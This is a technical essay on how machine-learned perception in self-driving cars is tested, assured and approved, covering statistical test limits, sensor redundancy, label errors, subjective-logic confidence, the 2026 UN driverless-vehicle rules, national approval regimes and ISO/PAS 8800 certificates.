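A manufacturer could avoid these assumptions by driving the finished vehicle and counting collisions. If collisions occur at random, once every $D$ kilometres on average, the probability of driving $x$ kilometres without one is $e^{-x/D}$. To show with 95% confidence that the vehicle is at least as good as the target, this probability must be at most 5%:

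$$e^{-x/D} \le 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad x \ge 3.0\,D$$

For a target of one collision per 3.85 million km, the fleet must drive about 11.5 million km without a collision. If it has one, the distance rises to about 18.3 million km.

A vehicle that is safer than the target can easily fail this test. One that is twice as safe has only a 22% chance of completing the 11.5 million km without a collision, and one that is ten times as safe has a 74% chance. The result also applies only to the software version and kinds of road tested.

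Deaths are far rarer than collisions. In BMW's simplified example, human drivers cause ten deaths per billion hours of driving, so showing that automated vehicles match them would take 300 million hours without a death. A thousand cars driving day and night would need 34 years to cover that. Werling and colleagues call this the "approval trap".

Testing one scenario at a time hardly helps if the car remains a black box. Werling and colleagues estimate that showing a car meets the stopped-vehicle target would take two million successful encounters, or six million for 95% confidence. At one encounter every 50 hours, two million encounters would take 100 million hours of driving.

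### What redundancy saves

BMW's approach is to test the parts separately and calculate how the whole system behaves. In the simplified design, the camera, lidar and radar each check for obstacles, and the car makes an emergency stop if at least two of them detect one. The car can therefore still brake when one sensor misses an obstacle, and it won't stop for a false alarm from only one sensor.

Suppose the three sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 pedestrians in 1,000 encounters. Werling and colleagues estimate each failure probability as the number of misses plus one, divided by 1,002, so that a sensor with no misses doesn't count as perfect. The car fails to brake if two or more sensors fail:

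$$p = p_1p_2 + p_1p_3 + p_2p_3 - 2p_1p_2p_3 \approx 1.1 \times 10^{-5}$$

To reach the same estimate by testing the complete system would take about 100,000 encounters without a failure, so the design reduces the test data needed by a factor of 100.

The saving in tests grows as the target gets stricter, because two sensors must fail at once. To meet the stopped-vehicle target of $5 \times 10^{-7}$, each sensor could fail about once in 2,450 encounters. By the same estimation method, 2,450 encounters in which no sensor misses the vehicle would replace two million tests of the whole car, which is about 800 times as many.

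This calculation depends on the sensors failing independently. Werling and colleagues justify that assumption by noting that the three sensors rely on different physics, and in their example BMW also trains the three networks on separate datasets. These measures make shared failures less likely but don't rule them out. If one encounter in 10,000 involved something that caused two sensors to fail at once, such as a pedestrian in an unusual costume behind thick spray, the car would fail about ten times as often as calculated.

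The 1,000 encounters would probably not reveal this. Without the independence assumption, 1,000 encounters with no joint failure show only that the joint failure rate is below about 0.3%. The hundredfold saving comes from the assumption, so the team has to support that assumption with other evidence. BMW's framework has a separate validation step for dependent performance. Werling and colleagues also advise using cautious estimates, or splitting a scenario into smaller ones, when several probabilities depend on a common influence.

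### Wrong labels and leaked test images

All these calculations begin with a miss rate from labelled test data. If the labels are wrong, the calculated crash rate is wrong too.

Suppose a component is required to have a recall of 98%, and it detects 39,800 of the 40,000 objects in its test set, a recall of 99.5%. Of 1,000 labels checked, three are wrong.

At that rate, about 120 of the 40,000 labels are wrong, compared with 200 recorded misses. The component's true recall could be as high as 99.8% (80 misses) if all 120 were among the recorded misses, or as low as 99.2% (320 misses) if all were among the passes. A sample of 1,000 labels is too small to rule out an error rate of 0.9%, which would lower the worst case to 98.6%.

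The component meets its requirement in each case. But if the requirement allowed only one miss in 10,000, the test set would contain about 30 times as many wrong labels as permitted misses, and the result would mostly reflect the annotators' errors. Rechecking a few hundred apparent misses by hand takes little work. Checking the passes takes much more, and label errors are likely there too, because a network trained on the same annotators' labels tends to repeat their mistakes.

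Leakage between training and test data always inflates the test score. For example, a network might detect 99.9% of the signs in its training data and 97% of new ones. If half the signs in the test set also appear in the training set, the network scores 98.45% and passes, although it will detect only 97% of signs on new roads.

Developers can leak information from the test set without copying any of its images into the training data. Suppose they train 20 versions of a network, each with a true recall of 97.5%, and test them all on the same 1,000 signs. By chance, the best version will score about 98.4% if the versions make unrelated errors, and somewhat less if they share many errors. If the developers report only that score, the network will pass even though the true recall of all 20 versions is below the requirement. Willers and colleagues therefore want the final test set to remain unseen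 until the end, and suggest recording test data on different days and in different places from the training data.

### Which misses should count?

A score that treats every object alike can be misleading, even on a clean test set. Suppose two networks are tested on 1,000 pedestrians, of whom 100 are close enough to matter for safety.

| | Close pedestrians missed | Distant pedestrians missed | Ordinary recall | Recall for close pedestrians |
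|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 1 of 100 | 99 of 900 | 90% | 99% |
| Network B | 20 of 100 | 30 of 900 | 95% | 80% |

Network B has the better ordinary score but is much more dangerous. Willers and colleagues propose that a network need only detect the objects relevant to safety or, failing that, report low confidence so that the vehicle can react.

Someone must then decide which objects are relevant, and a team could improve its score by counting only objects closer to the car. Salay and colleagues base the cutoff on braking distance. A car with speed $v$ and comfortable deceleration $a$ should detect a stopped vehicle at a distance of $v^2/2a$ plus a four-metre gap, which is about 35 metres for their car at 40 km/h. Their metric counts only misses of the vehicle directly ahead, and the team calculates it separately for each hazard and each kind of scene.

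A sharp limit can also be too strict. A detection that comes two metres late fails, although the car may still stop in time or at least hit the obstacle more slowly. Werling and colleagues therefore record the distance at which each sensor detects the obstacle accurately enough, and simulate what happens next. This takes more work than applying a sharp limit but keeps the information that matters for injuries.

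Engineers can account for severity in training as well as in testing. They can weight dangerous cases more heavily in the loss function or, as Abrecht and colleagues point out, include them more often in the training data.

### Calculating with doubt

Suppose a supplier provided the test data for the same component and only asserts that the data represent road conditions. The team then has a precise test result, a small measured doubt about the labels, and an unmeasured doubt about whether the data are representative.

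Subjective logic is a way to combine them. In *Uncertainty-Aware Evaluation of Quantitative ML Safety Requirements* (2024), Burton, Herd and Zacchi use it to evaluate the safety requirements of a learned component from quantitative evidence. The logic describes a claim by three numbers that add up to 1: belief $b$, disbelief $d$ and uncertainty $u$. For $r$ passed and $s$ failed tests, they are

$$b = \frac{r}{r+s+2}, \qquad d = \frac{s}{r+s+2}, \qquad u = \frac{2}{r+s+2}$$

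The uncertainty $u$ is 1 before any tests and shrinks as results come in. The expected recall is $b + u/2$, since the usual convention is to split the uncertainty evenly between success and failure.

If the test result depends on something doubtful, such as the labels, engineers multiply its belief and disbelief by the belief $t$ in the labels. Whatever is left over becomes uncertainty:

$$b' = t\,b, \qquad d' = t\,d, \qquad u' = 1 - t\,(b+d)$$

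For the labels, 997 correct out of 1,000 gives $t = 0.995$. For the supplier's assertion, someone has to choose a value, such as $t = 0.99$. The table shows each step, with the lower end of a 95% interval.

| Evidence included | Belief | Uncertainty | Expected recall | Lower limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test results | 0.9950 | 0.00005 | 99.50% | 99.4% |
| Test results and label check | 0.9900 | 0.0050 | 99.25% | 98.2% |
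| Test results, label check and supplier's assertion | 0.9801 | 0.0150 | 98.76% | 96.3% |

The expected recall is still above the required 98%, but the lower limit has fallen below it. A team that compared only the expected value with the target would accept the component, and one that wanted 95% confidence would reject it.

More tests of the same kind would not help. The doubts raise the uncertainty to 0.015, the level expected after only about 130 tests, so nearly all the benefit of running 40,000 tests is lost. Ten times as many tests would leave the lower limit at 96.3%. It would reach 98% only if belief in the supplier's assertion rose from 0.99 to about 0.999. The team should therefore spend its money on checking the supplier's data against its own road recordings.

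Herd and Burton (2024), in *Can you trust your ML metrics?*, applied the same method to a real network that recognises German traffic signs. The network identified 470 of 480 images of construction signs, a recall of 98%. The cautious estimate was 95.6% after allowing for the sample size, and 94% after also allowing for poor calibration. (They describe these as the lower ends of 95% intervals, but the widths fit 99% intervals better.) The cautious estimate was 91% when the dataset covered 99% of driving conditions, and 70% when it covered 90%.

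Even these estimates may be too optimistic, because the formula treats the 480 images as independent tests. The images come from the German benchmark, which has 30 images of each physical sign, so they show only 16 signs. Counting each sign as one test would raise the initial uncertainty from 0.004 to 0.11.

### Are such confidence numbers worth having?

Critics object that the calculation turns opinions into numbers. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, a 2023 paper from the Fraunhofer Institute for Cognitive Systems, notes that methods of this type need reliable confidence values, which themselves involve uncertainty and judgement. The 0.99 for the supplier is clearly such a value. In *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026), a detector finds 2,334 of 2,440 traffic cones, which gives an uncertainty of only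 0.0008. The researchers manually increase this uncertainty because the count does not reflect how little they may know about the quality of the dataset.

The best reply is that teams make this judgement whether or not they write it down. A team that reports 99.5% and says nothing about its supplier has in effect set its belief in the supplier to 1. If the team writes the number down, a reviewer can dispute it and recalculate. The result may be sensitive to small changes. Here, a change from 0.99 to 0.999 decides whether the component passes, but the reviewer knows which judgement to question.

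The objection that nobody knows what the final number means is harder to answer. Herd and Burton describe an older method that counts how many listed doubts a team has eliminated. Eliminating three out of five gives a confidence of 3/5, but this doesn't mean the claim is 60% likely to be true. Subjective logic produces a result that looks more like a probability, but it depends on conventions, including the 2 in the formulas and the rule for discounting. Herd and Burton say that the right value for the first depends on the application, and they chose the discounting rule from several. They acknowledge that the approach still needs empirical tests of how well its intervals match the real statistical uncertainty.

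Some doubts also cannot be quantified. The Fraunhofer paper cites the economist Sheila Dow's point that a probability is measurable only if the range of possible outcomes is known. A team that can estimate how often its network misses signs in fog still has no basis for estimating how often the network will encounter a hazard nobody has thought of.

The main alternative is to justify confidence in words instead of numbers. For each important step in the argument, the team explains why it trusts the evidence, which doubts remain, and why they are too small to matter. This avoids made-up numbers but, as the same Fraunhofer paper points out, doesn't quantify the risk that the overall claim is false. The paper recommends combining qualitative arguments with quantitative evidence and revising both after release.

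Given these weaknesses, the numbers are more useful for rejecting an argument than for accepting one. A component that falls short of 98% under generous assumptions about its data needs more work, however the interval is interpreted. If it passes, the result is only as reliable as those assumptions, and an assessor still has to decide whether to believe the supplier.

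## What part do the tables play in approving and certifying vehicles?

The assessor and the consequences of a bad verdict depend on what people mean by "certification". In type approval, a government authority decides before sale whether a vehicle type meets the legal requirements. In self-certification, the system used by the US federal government, the manufacturer itself declares that the requirements are met. A private certification company, usually hired by the manufacturer, can audit a process or product against a standard and issue a certificate. Outside experts can also assess a safety case and report their opinion without approving anything.

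| Act | Who decides | Who sees the concern-to-mitigation table | What a gap can lead to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type approval | A government authority | The authority, if the manufacturer puts the table in its safety case | Questions, extra tests or refusal |
| Self-certification | The manufacturer | Nobody outside the company before sale | Nothing before sale; a recall or lawsuit if the gap contributes to crashes |
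| Private certificate | A certification company | Its auditors, if the manufacturer offers the table as evidence | A correction, or no certificate |
| Independent assessment | Nobody; the experts only advise | The experts | Criticism that the manufacturer or an authority may act on |

These entries describe what the procedures allow. No public record shows that a concern-to-mitigation table determined whether a vehicle was approved. A table could have influenced a decision without outsiders knowing, because manufacturers tend to keep their safety cases private. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents the American car industry, raised the exposure of confidential business information as one of its worries when it commented on new UN rules.

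### The UN rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026, a UN forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The regulation has two parallel texts because countries regulate vehicles in different ways. UN Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 agreement whose members recognise each other's type approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 falls under a 1998 agreement whose members, including the United States, incorporate such rules into their national systems.

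Both texts cover Level 3 systems, which drive by themselves in certain situations but need a person to take over in others, and all higher levels of automation. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* and Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describe the manufacturer's main duties:

- run a safety management system, meaning the company's procedures for managing safety over the whole life of the driving system, and have it audited
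- present a safety case that the system poses no unreasonable risk and drives at least as safely as a competent and careful human
- test in simulation, on a track and on the road, with test environments that meet credibility criteria
- monitor the vehicles after sale and report on their performance
- fit a recorder that stores safety-relevant data.

Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, told the forum in March 2026 that the rules rely more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests. The remark appears in *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations. A concern-to-mitigation table fits this approach well because a safety case, unlike a pass/fail test, has to explain how the engineers dealt with each weakness.

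Regulation No. 185 cannot take effect before the end of January 2027, so no authority can have approved a car under it yet. A legal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives member countries six months to object, and the regulation takes effect unless more than one-fifth of them do. UN News had expected the rules to enter into force about a month after adoption, which was too early for this regulation.

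Once the regulation applies, one authority's assessment of a safety case will count in many countries. Switzerland asked whether the requirements on authorities' competence also apply to those that only receive an approval granted elsewhere. GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) records the British representative's answer that they apply only to the authority granting the approval. If that authority overlooks a weak row in the table on, say, unreliable confidence estimates, the other authorities are not required to have the competence to spot it.

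### How an assessor might use a table

A separate guidance document will explain how to apply the UN rules without adding obligations. It is still a draft, and the forum may adopt it in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026). Under a proposal summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, the guidance's examples would be neither exhaustive nor compulsory, and authorities would assess each safety case on its own merits. Assessors would therefore have no official checklist of concerns.

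A European Commission proposal for the guidance, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), covers confirmatory tests, which an authority uses to check the manufacturer's evidence. When choosing scenarios, the assessor may consider the description of the system, its safety concept and the claims in the safety case. The tests can be virtual and can take place inside the ODD, at its edge or outside it.

For the stop-sign network, a row on brittleness might lead the manufacturer to claim that the car detects signs in fog with a visibility of 350 metres or more. An assessor could test the car at a visibility of 350 metres, then at 200 metres to see whether it detects that it has left its ODD. Without the row, the safety case might contain no claim about fog, and an assessor working only from the claims would not think to test it. A published list of concerns, such as the fourteen from Bosch, would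 give the assessor a second source of test ideas that doesn't depend on the manufacturer.

These tests cannot replace the manufacturer's evidence. Suppose the car passes 20 stop signs in fog and detects them all. A network that misses 5% of signs would detect all 20 in 36% of such tests, and one that misses 0.5% would do so in 90%. To show with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 0.5%, the assessor would need about 600 encounters without a miss. A short test can expose a network that falls far short of the manufacturer's claims, but the approval still depends mainly on documents.

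The draft guidance also addresses coverage, or how much of the ODD the evidence represents. The Commission proposed judging it by the operating environment, the driving skills required, the types of scenario and the rules of the road, but conceded that none of these can robustly document coverage alone. All four describe the driving task, so evidence could cover each of them well and still not reveal that a network is overconfident or depends on the hedges behind the signs. The concern column would add such weaknesses to the assessment of coverage.

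The part of the draft on crashes during testing comes closest to requiring a concern-to-mitigation entry. SAE, the engineers' association, proposed that manufacturers must analyse the root cause of any collision involving the driving system in their own road tests or in confirmatory tests. If the system helped cause the collision, the manufacturer would have to show before approval how it had dealt with the causes. This would pair a cause with a measure, much like a row of the Bosch table. But it would cover only problems that have already led to a collision, and the root cause may be hard to find when the network is opaque.

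Manufacturers still choose most of the numbers. In its proposal on what counts as "sufficient" testing of the fallback response, the Commission removed references to statistical methods for choosing a sample size. Manufacturers should instead explain their choice and number of scenarios. The Commission also suggests that ISO/IEC 17025, a standard for laboratory competence, could help assess test laboratories, but nobody would need accreditation to it.

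### Where machine learning appears in the rules

The UN rules leave the choice of technology to the manufacturer. *Automated driving moves closer to deployment as UN adopts global safety framework* (2026), from CLEPA, the European association of car-parts suppliers, calls them "strictly technology-neutral". Manufacturers have the same duty to show that the vehicle is safe whether it uses a neural network or a hand-written program. GlobalAutoRegs lists the ODD, simulation, safety cases and reporting among the subjects of the draft guidance, but not machine learning, training data or ISO/PAS 8800.

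The draft global regulation contained a statement on the use of AI, which the suppliers' association CLEPA and the international carmakers' association OICA proposed to clarify in *ADS* (2025). Japan has since collected views from governments and industry on end-to-end driving systems, in which every step is learned. GlobalAutoRegs reports broad agreement that Regulation No. 185 generally applies to these systems and that they should not be treated as a special case.

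Japan's consultation also covered training data, retraining and explainability, which are much closer to rows of the concern tables than anything in the present list of subjects. The next step is to discuss amending the regulation or changing the guidance. This may take a while, because the mandate the drafting group has requested allows until January 2029 for final drafts, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

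For now, the manufacturer decides whether to draw up a table. A safety case for a learned detector would be hard to defend if it ignored the differences between the training data and conditions on the road, but the authority would have to base that objection on the manufacturer's general duty to show an absence of unreasonable risk. Some authorities may press the objection harder than others.

According to another document summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, on AI in automotive safety systems, each retrained version of a regulated system needs new validation, verification and assessment, and a controlled release under UN Regulation No. 156, which covers software updates.

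### Monitoring after sale

Under the UN rules, manufacturers must keep monitoring their vehicles and report what they find. The draft guidance distinguishes short-term reports, which follow particular events, from periodic ones, and defines thresholds for "critical occurrences". Manufacturers also track safety performance indicators, ongoing measurements of how well the vehicles drive. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS*, the drafters had settled the report templates by spring 2026 but were still working on how to measure driving outside the ODD and how to turn reported events into new test scenarios.

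This duty bears directly on distributional shift, but reported events will reveal only a small part of what a network gets wrong. If 10,000 cars each drive 10,000 miles a year and pass 200 stop signs per 1,000 miles, together they pass 20 million signs a year. If they miss 0.5% of those signs, and one miss in 10,000 ends in a reportable crash, there are 100,000 misses a year and ten reports. To learn which signs the network misses, the manufacturer has to record misses that did no harm, for instance by comparing detections with a map of stop junctions.

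The authority then has to decide whether a pattern is serious enough to act on. SAE proposed counting a performance problem as an unreasonable risk only if an analysis of its frequency and severity within the declared ODD shows that it is one. The manufacturer would therefore need to know how often a weakness occurs and what the car does when it occurs, but a typical concern-to-mitigation table doesn't include either.

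The Alliance for Automotive Innovation objected to the draft's reporting thresholds. It said the injury threshold, "medical attention", could include someone who buys a bandage at a pharmacy, and that a car that needs towing may have only a damaged sensor. Both objections have some merit, because many trivial reports can hide the important ones. But for a learned component, a threshold based only on serious injury would probably be worse, since a new weakness should show up in minor events long before it kills anyone.

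### Europe, Britain and China

The EU already has type-approval rules for the driving systems of fully automated vehicles, Regulation 2022/1426. According to its introduction, the regulation sets out a safety management system, parameters for traffic scenarios, and criteria for assessing test results, especially those from simulation. Authorities must assess whether the manufacturer's safety concept deals with the relevant scenarios, hazards and risks. The manufacturer must report data from vehicles in use to the type-approval authorities. The European Commission (2026) amended the regulation in March 2026. The changes included a new annex and a replacement for a figure showing distances during turns and crossings.

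Like AMLAS, these criteria start from hazards on the road rather than from weaknesses of neural networks. A concern-to-mitigation table would be part of the lower-level explanation of why the perception system can handle a given scenario.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 could make the concerns more explicit in vehicle approval. Most of its duties for high-risk AI do not apply directly to vehicles that have their own type-approval law. Instead, the Act requires the Commission to take the high-risk requirements into account when writing new vehicle rules on AI safety components. One of those requirements is that training, validation and test data be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. This overlaps heavily with the Bosch rows on distribution mismatch and labelling quality, but it will apply to carmakers only if the Commission writes it into vehicle law.

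Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 lets ministers authorise vehicles that can safely drive themselves. The government must write safety principles aimed at making these vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. This benchmark is almost the same as the one in the UN rules, and it likewise doesn't specify how a network should meet it.

China published its first mandatory standard for Level 3 and Level 4 driving systems, GB 44721-2026, on 30 July 2026. A Level 4 system can bring the car to a safe stop without help from a person. The standard replaces a recommended one from 2024 and covers passenger and goods vehicles but not automatic parking (SESEC, *China Issues First Mandatory Standard for L3/L4 Automated Driving System*). It applies to new vehicle types from 1 July 2027 and to all types a year later. Companies may not produce, sell or import vehicles that fail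 to comply (Ian, 2026, *Lidar mandate in China's first L3/L4 self-driving standard for 2027 debunked*).

The Chinese approach combines documents with tests. Manufacturers must strengthen their safety assurance over the whole product life cycle and carry out simulation, field and road tests, according to Xinhua's *China unveils safety standard for autonomous driving systems* (2026). IGARR's *China* (2026) lists safety case assessment alongside conformity tests. A Chinese representative told the UN working party that the national rules build on the draft global regulation but add more detailed provisions.

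One such detail is what a car must do when it can no longer drive safely. If the driver of a Level 3 car does not take over, the car must be able to change lanes and try to stop at the roadside. It may stop in its own lane only if a severe failure makes the roadside unsafe. It must switch on its hazard lights, and the driving system may not start again until someone restarts the powertrain. An inspector can check all of this on a track. It is much harder to specify such a check for whether the camera network recognises an unfamiliar sign. The standard also leaves some of the perception design open. Ian points out that the June draft did not require lidar even at Level 4.

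### Self-certification in the United States

Under US federal law, manufacturers certify their own vehicles. The Motor Vehicle Safety Act requires federal standards to be objective and measurable, so that a company can determine for itself whether its vehicle complies. A standard could therefore specify a braking distance but not "sufficient measures against brittleness".

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation therefore supported adopting the global regulation but argued that much of it would not fit into federal standards. Its strongest argument is that the safety case and the management system regulate a company's internal processes, set no minimum level of safety, and depend on the judgement of whoever reviews them, third party or not. It also said that the comparison with a competent and careful driver cannot yet be quantified, and objected that the rules never define "sufficient" validation.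 It wants objective, scenario-based tests with acceptance criteria.

The criticism of subjectivity is fair, as it is for ISO/PAS 8800, but fixed tests have a particular weakness for learned components. If the regulator publishes the exact scenarios, developers can train on them, which will inflate the results just as leaking test images into the training data does. Keeping the scenarios secret would prevent this, but then manufacturers could not certify themselves. A test with published rules but randomly chosen scenes might avoid both problems, though it would need a very large supply of scenes to demonstrate low miss rates.

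The UN vote does not change American law by itself. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's (NHTSA's) *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each member of the 1998 agreement should start its own process to adopt all or part of a global regulation. A country that finds it cannot do so gives its reason in writing. NHTSA has separately proposed a voluntary programme, AV STEP. According to NTEA's *ADS-equipped Vehicle Safety, Transparency, and Evaluation Program*, applications would include independent assessments of a company's safety processes. An outside assessor could then see a concern-to-mitigation table before the vehicle is in wide use, but only if the company chose to take part.

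States add their own rules on permits, safety drivers and liability. In California, for example, a manufacturer needs a permit from the Department of Motor Vehicles to test or deploy driverless cars. A company may therefore have to explain its safety work to a state even if no federal authority has asked to see it.

### Certificates for ISO/PAS 8800

Since 2025, several companies have announced certificates for ISO/PAS 8800. They come from private certifiers and do not permit anyone to sell a car.

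| Holder | Certifier | Announced | Subject of the certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MUNIK, a Chinese automotive safety firm | DEKRA | April 2025 | A development process |
| Geely Auto | SGS-TÜV Saar | June 2025 | A safety process |
| Synopsys, a chip-design company | SGS-TÜV Saar | March 2026 | A product that secures network traffic |
| XPeng | UL Solutions | May 2026 | "Automotive AI safety", with no further description |
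| Dongfeng's research centre | TÜV Rheinland | August 2026 | Management processes |

The entries for MUNIK and XPeng are based on company announcements: a press release from MUNIK (2025) and Internet Info Agency's *XPeng Earns ISO 8800 Certification* (2026). For Geely, the certifier, SGS, reports several audits during a project in *Geely Auto Secures AI Safety Process Certification under ISO/PAS 8800:2024* (2025) and concludes that Geely's new "safety process architecture" fully complies with the specification. The SGS announcement gives no audit criteria, findings or test results, and names no vehicle or network.

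Geely (2025) described the same certificate more broadly, as a certification for its "road vehicle safety and AI systems", and credited the German accreditation body DAkkS. Accreditation bodies check the companies that issue certificates, and SGS-TÜV Saar issued this one. Readers of Geely's description could easily conclude that the AI in its cars had been certified, but SGS describes a certificate for how Geely develops that AI.

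A good process can still produce a weak network. Two teams could follow the same certified procedure, with the same table of concerns, and end up with one detector that misses 1% of stop signs and another that misses 5%. The procedure should lead the second team to notice the problem and respond to it, but the certificate doesn't show whether the team did so.

The only product certificate in the list is for a component that isn't a trained model. *World First* (Suriyanarayanan, 2026) presents Synopsys's product as a building block for chips that protects data travelling over a vehicle's internal Ethernet network. The block is relevant to AI safety because corrupted or delayed camera data can cause a driving model to fail. But most of the Bosch concerns, such as labelling quality or brittleness, don't apply to the block because it doesn't learn from data.

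Synopsys gives its customers unusually full documentation: an AI safety analysis, a safety manual, an assurance argument and the certifier's assessment report. A carmaker buying a learned detector would want the same documents. It could then compare the supplier's safety concerns with its own and see which ones the supplier had left to the vehicle's designers.

TÜV Rheinland (2026) states that its certificate for Dongfeng covers only the management processes of a research and development centre. The company adds that evidence structured according to ISO/PAS 8800 "may also be relevant" for type approval. An authority could find such evidence useful, but a process certificate would not relieve it of assessing the vehicle's own safety case.

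The specification also leaves certifiers a lot to interpret. TÜV Rheinland warns on a page advertising its services that the requirements are "not always clearly defined", and it offers training. UL Solutions sells consulting and gap analysis to companies that want to comply. An ISO report on applying the specification to automotive examples might make audits more uniform, but work on it began only in June 2026, according to DIN's *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases*. Four of the five certificates in the list were issued before then. Two certifiers could therefore have demanded very different evidence for each row of the same concern-to-mitigation table, and readers could not tell from their published statements.

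## What can a concern-to-mitigation table miss?

Even if every certifier demanded strong evidence for every row, a car could still crash for a reason the table doesn't list. Mitigations can also fail together, or improve a network's test results without making the vehicle safer. Safety engineers have proposed remedies for these weaknesses, whose importance can be partly judged from failures on public roads.

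### Showing that nothing is missing

In a safety case that works through a table, the team shows that it has dealt with each listed concern and concludes that the network is acceptably safe. This conclusion depends on the unstated assumption that there are no other concerns, yet the Bosch list has already grown from nine to fourteen.

*Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) proposes a stricter kind of safety case, in which the sub-claims should guarantee the claim above them instead of merely supporting it. When an argument works through a list, engineers add a "side claim" stating that the list is complete and that what holds for each item also holds for the whole. They need evidence for the side claim, and a reviewer can challenge it. Early in development, the team can insert a side claim that reads "something missing here" and leave it without evidence as a reminder.

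For the stop-sign network, the side claim would be that it can become unsafe only through the fourteen Bosch concerns, and nobody has the evidence to support that. The method doesn't supply any missing concerns, but it does keep a team from presenting the list as complete.

Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues (2025), in *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles*, try to make omissions less likely. The team, from the University of Warwick and the British self-driving company Wayve, objects that Assurance 2.0 has no standard way of dividing up a safety argument. Their framework splits development into requirements, testing and operation after release, and divides each phase into smaller steps. For each step, engineers consider six factors borrowed from factory quality control: people, machines, methods, materials, measurement and environment. This makes it easy to notice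 if nobody has thought about, say, the people who carry out the tests. But engineers can consider every factor and still miss a specific hazard, as a team that carefully considered "environment" in 2015 could have missed electric scooters.

A causal model of the driving environment starts from conditions on the road instead of the network. Engineers draw each condition as a node and each influence as an arrow. Heavy rain might have arrows to spray, dirt on the lens and longer braking distance, while spray has an arrow to missed signs. The engineers then check which row of the table covers each path to a missed sign. Abbaspour and colleagues use a cause tree, a simple relative of this method, to trace unintended hands-off driving to its root causes. Engineers can then set test scenarios and targets for each root cause.

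Data can reveal gaps in a causal model. If missed signs still cluster on certain streets after the team has accounted for rain, light and every other node in the model, the model probably lacks a cause. This works only for failures that already appear in the data. Nolte, Salem and colleagues (2025), in *What's Really Different with AI?*, conclude that engineers can reduce but never eliminate the uncertainty of an open world. They therefore call for careful monitoring after release and, in severe cases, for grounding the fleet until the manufacturer has fixed the problem.

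### Measures that exist only on paper

An entry in the table shows that a team has chosen a measure, but not that the team carried it out or that it helped. *Assessing a Safety Case* (Schnelle, Favaro and colleagues, 2025) describes how to score this at Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company. For each claim, assessors ask whether the company has specified a process and whether it has applied that process. They score the status of each piece of evidence separately.

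For labelling quality, written guidelines would count towards the first score, and records showing that annotators followed them would count towards the second. Two scores are much more informative than a single entry, but annotators can faithfully follow bad guidelines. Schnelle and colleagues call the method a starting point that is not conclusive on its own, and the company mainly uses the results for its own decisions.

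Bloomfield and Rushby suggest a harder test, which is to ask how likely the same evidence would be if the claim were false. One measure they discuss compares the two probabilities:

$$w = \frac{p - q}{p + q}$$

Here $p$ is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, and $q$ is the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. The weight $w$ is close to 1 for strong evidence, close to 0 for useless evidence and negative for evidence against the claim. The table gives $w$ for labelling guidelines, using assumed probabilities, and for tests of a network that should miss 0.5% of stop signs in fog but might miss 5%.

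| Evidence | Probability if the claim is true | Probability if it is false | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company has labelling guidelines (claim: the labels are accurate) | 95% | 90% | 0.03 |
| The network detects 20 of 20 signs in fog | 90% | 36% | 0.43 |
| The network detects 100 of 100 signs in fog | 61% | 0.6% | 0.98 |

Companies with bad labels usually have guidelines too, so having guidelines is hardly evidence of good labels. Passing the test with 100 signs is strong evidence, but a good network would fail it 39% of the time.

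Bloomfield and Rushby don't usually recommend calculating such numbers, and think rough judgements such as "low" or "high" are enough. In their example, engineers validated a procedure for judging test results on the previous version of a system, but the requirements have since changed slightly. They conclude that this evidence is worth nothing for the new version unless the engineers know more about what changed. A carmaker that retrains its network but keeps the old calibration report is in much the same position.

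### Mitigations that fail together

The Bosch table lists two mitigations for distributional shift over time: reliable confidence output and continuous updating. In the scheme that Willers and colleagues describe, both can depend on the network detecting that an image is unfamiliar, so they can fail together. If the network classifies a scooter rider as a pedestrian with high confidence, the car doesn't react to the unfamiliar image and the manufacturer may never receive it.

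Reliable confidence output appears in five of the nine rows, so the problem extends well beyond this one. A team can look for shared dependencies by listing what each mitigation depends on and checking for repeats, and it should do the same for evidence. In *LLMs as Judges* (2025), researchers used the language model DeepSeek-R1 to review a safety case for the part of Baidu's Apollo driving system that predicts how other road users will move. Its output included the objection that two goals relied on the same operating logs, which might not cover both design and operation. The objection is sensible and took little effort to get, but the model didn't strictly follow the format it had been given, and one good objection doesn't show how many others it would miss.

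A causal model can show how much a shared cause matters. Suppose it rains heavily 5% of the time, and a camera and a lidar each miss 1% of obstacles in other weather and 10% in heavy rain. Each sensor misses 1.45% overall. Multiplying these averages suggests that both miss the same obstacle about once in 4,800 cases. The correct calculation treats the two kinds of weather separately:

$$0.95 \times 0.01^2 + 0.05 \times 0.10^2 = 0.0595\%$$

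This is about once in 1,700 cases, nearly three times as often, and 84% of the joint misses happen in heavy rain. The team now knows that a mitigation for rain would help far more than a general improvement to either sensor. It still needs measured miss rates for each kind of weather, and the diagram can't show a shared cause that nobody drew in it. The diagram also has to include harmful side effects, such as a network performing worse in ordinary conditions after adversarial training.

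### From a better network to a safer car

Every row in the Bosch table is about the network, but whether people get hurt depends on how the whole vehicle behaves. Nolte and colleagues, from the Technical University of Braunschweig and companies including Mercedes-Benz and the truck maker MAN, cite an earlier paper's call for research that relates the performance scores of AI models to the safety of the whole system. ISO/PAS 8800 doesn't provide this link, because it takes the vehicle-level analysis as given. Researchers are also still working out how to measure the safety of an automated vehicle's behaviour.

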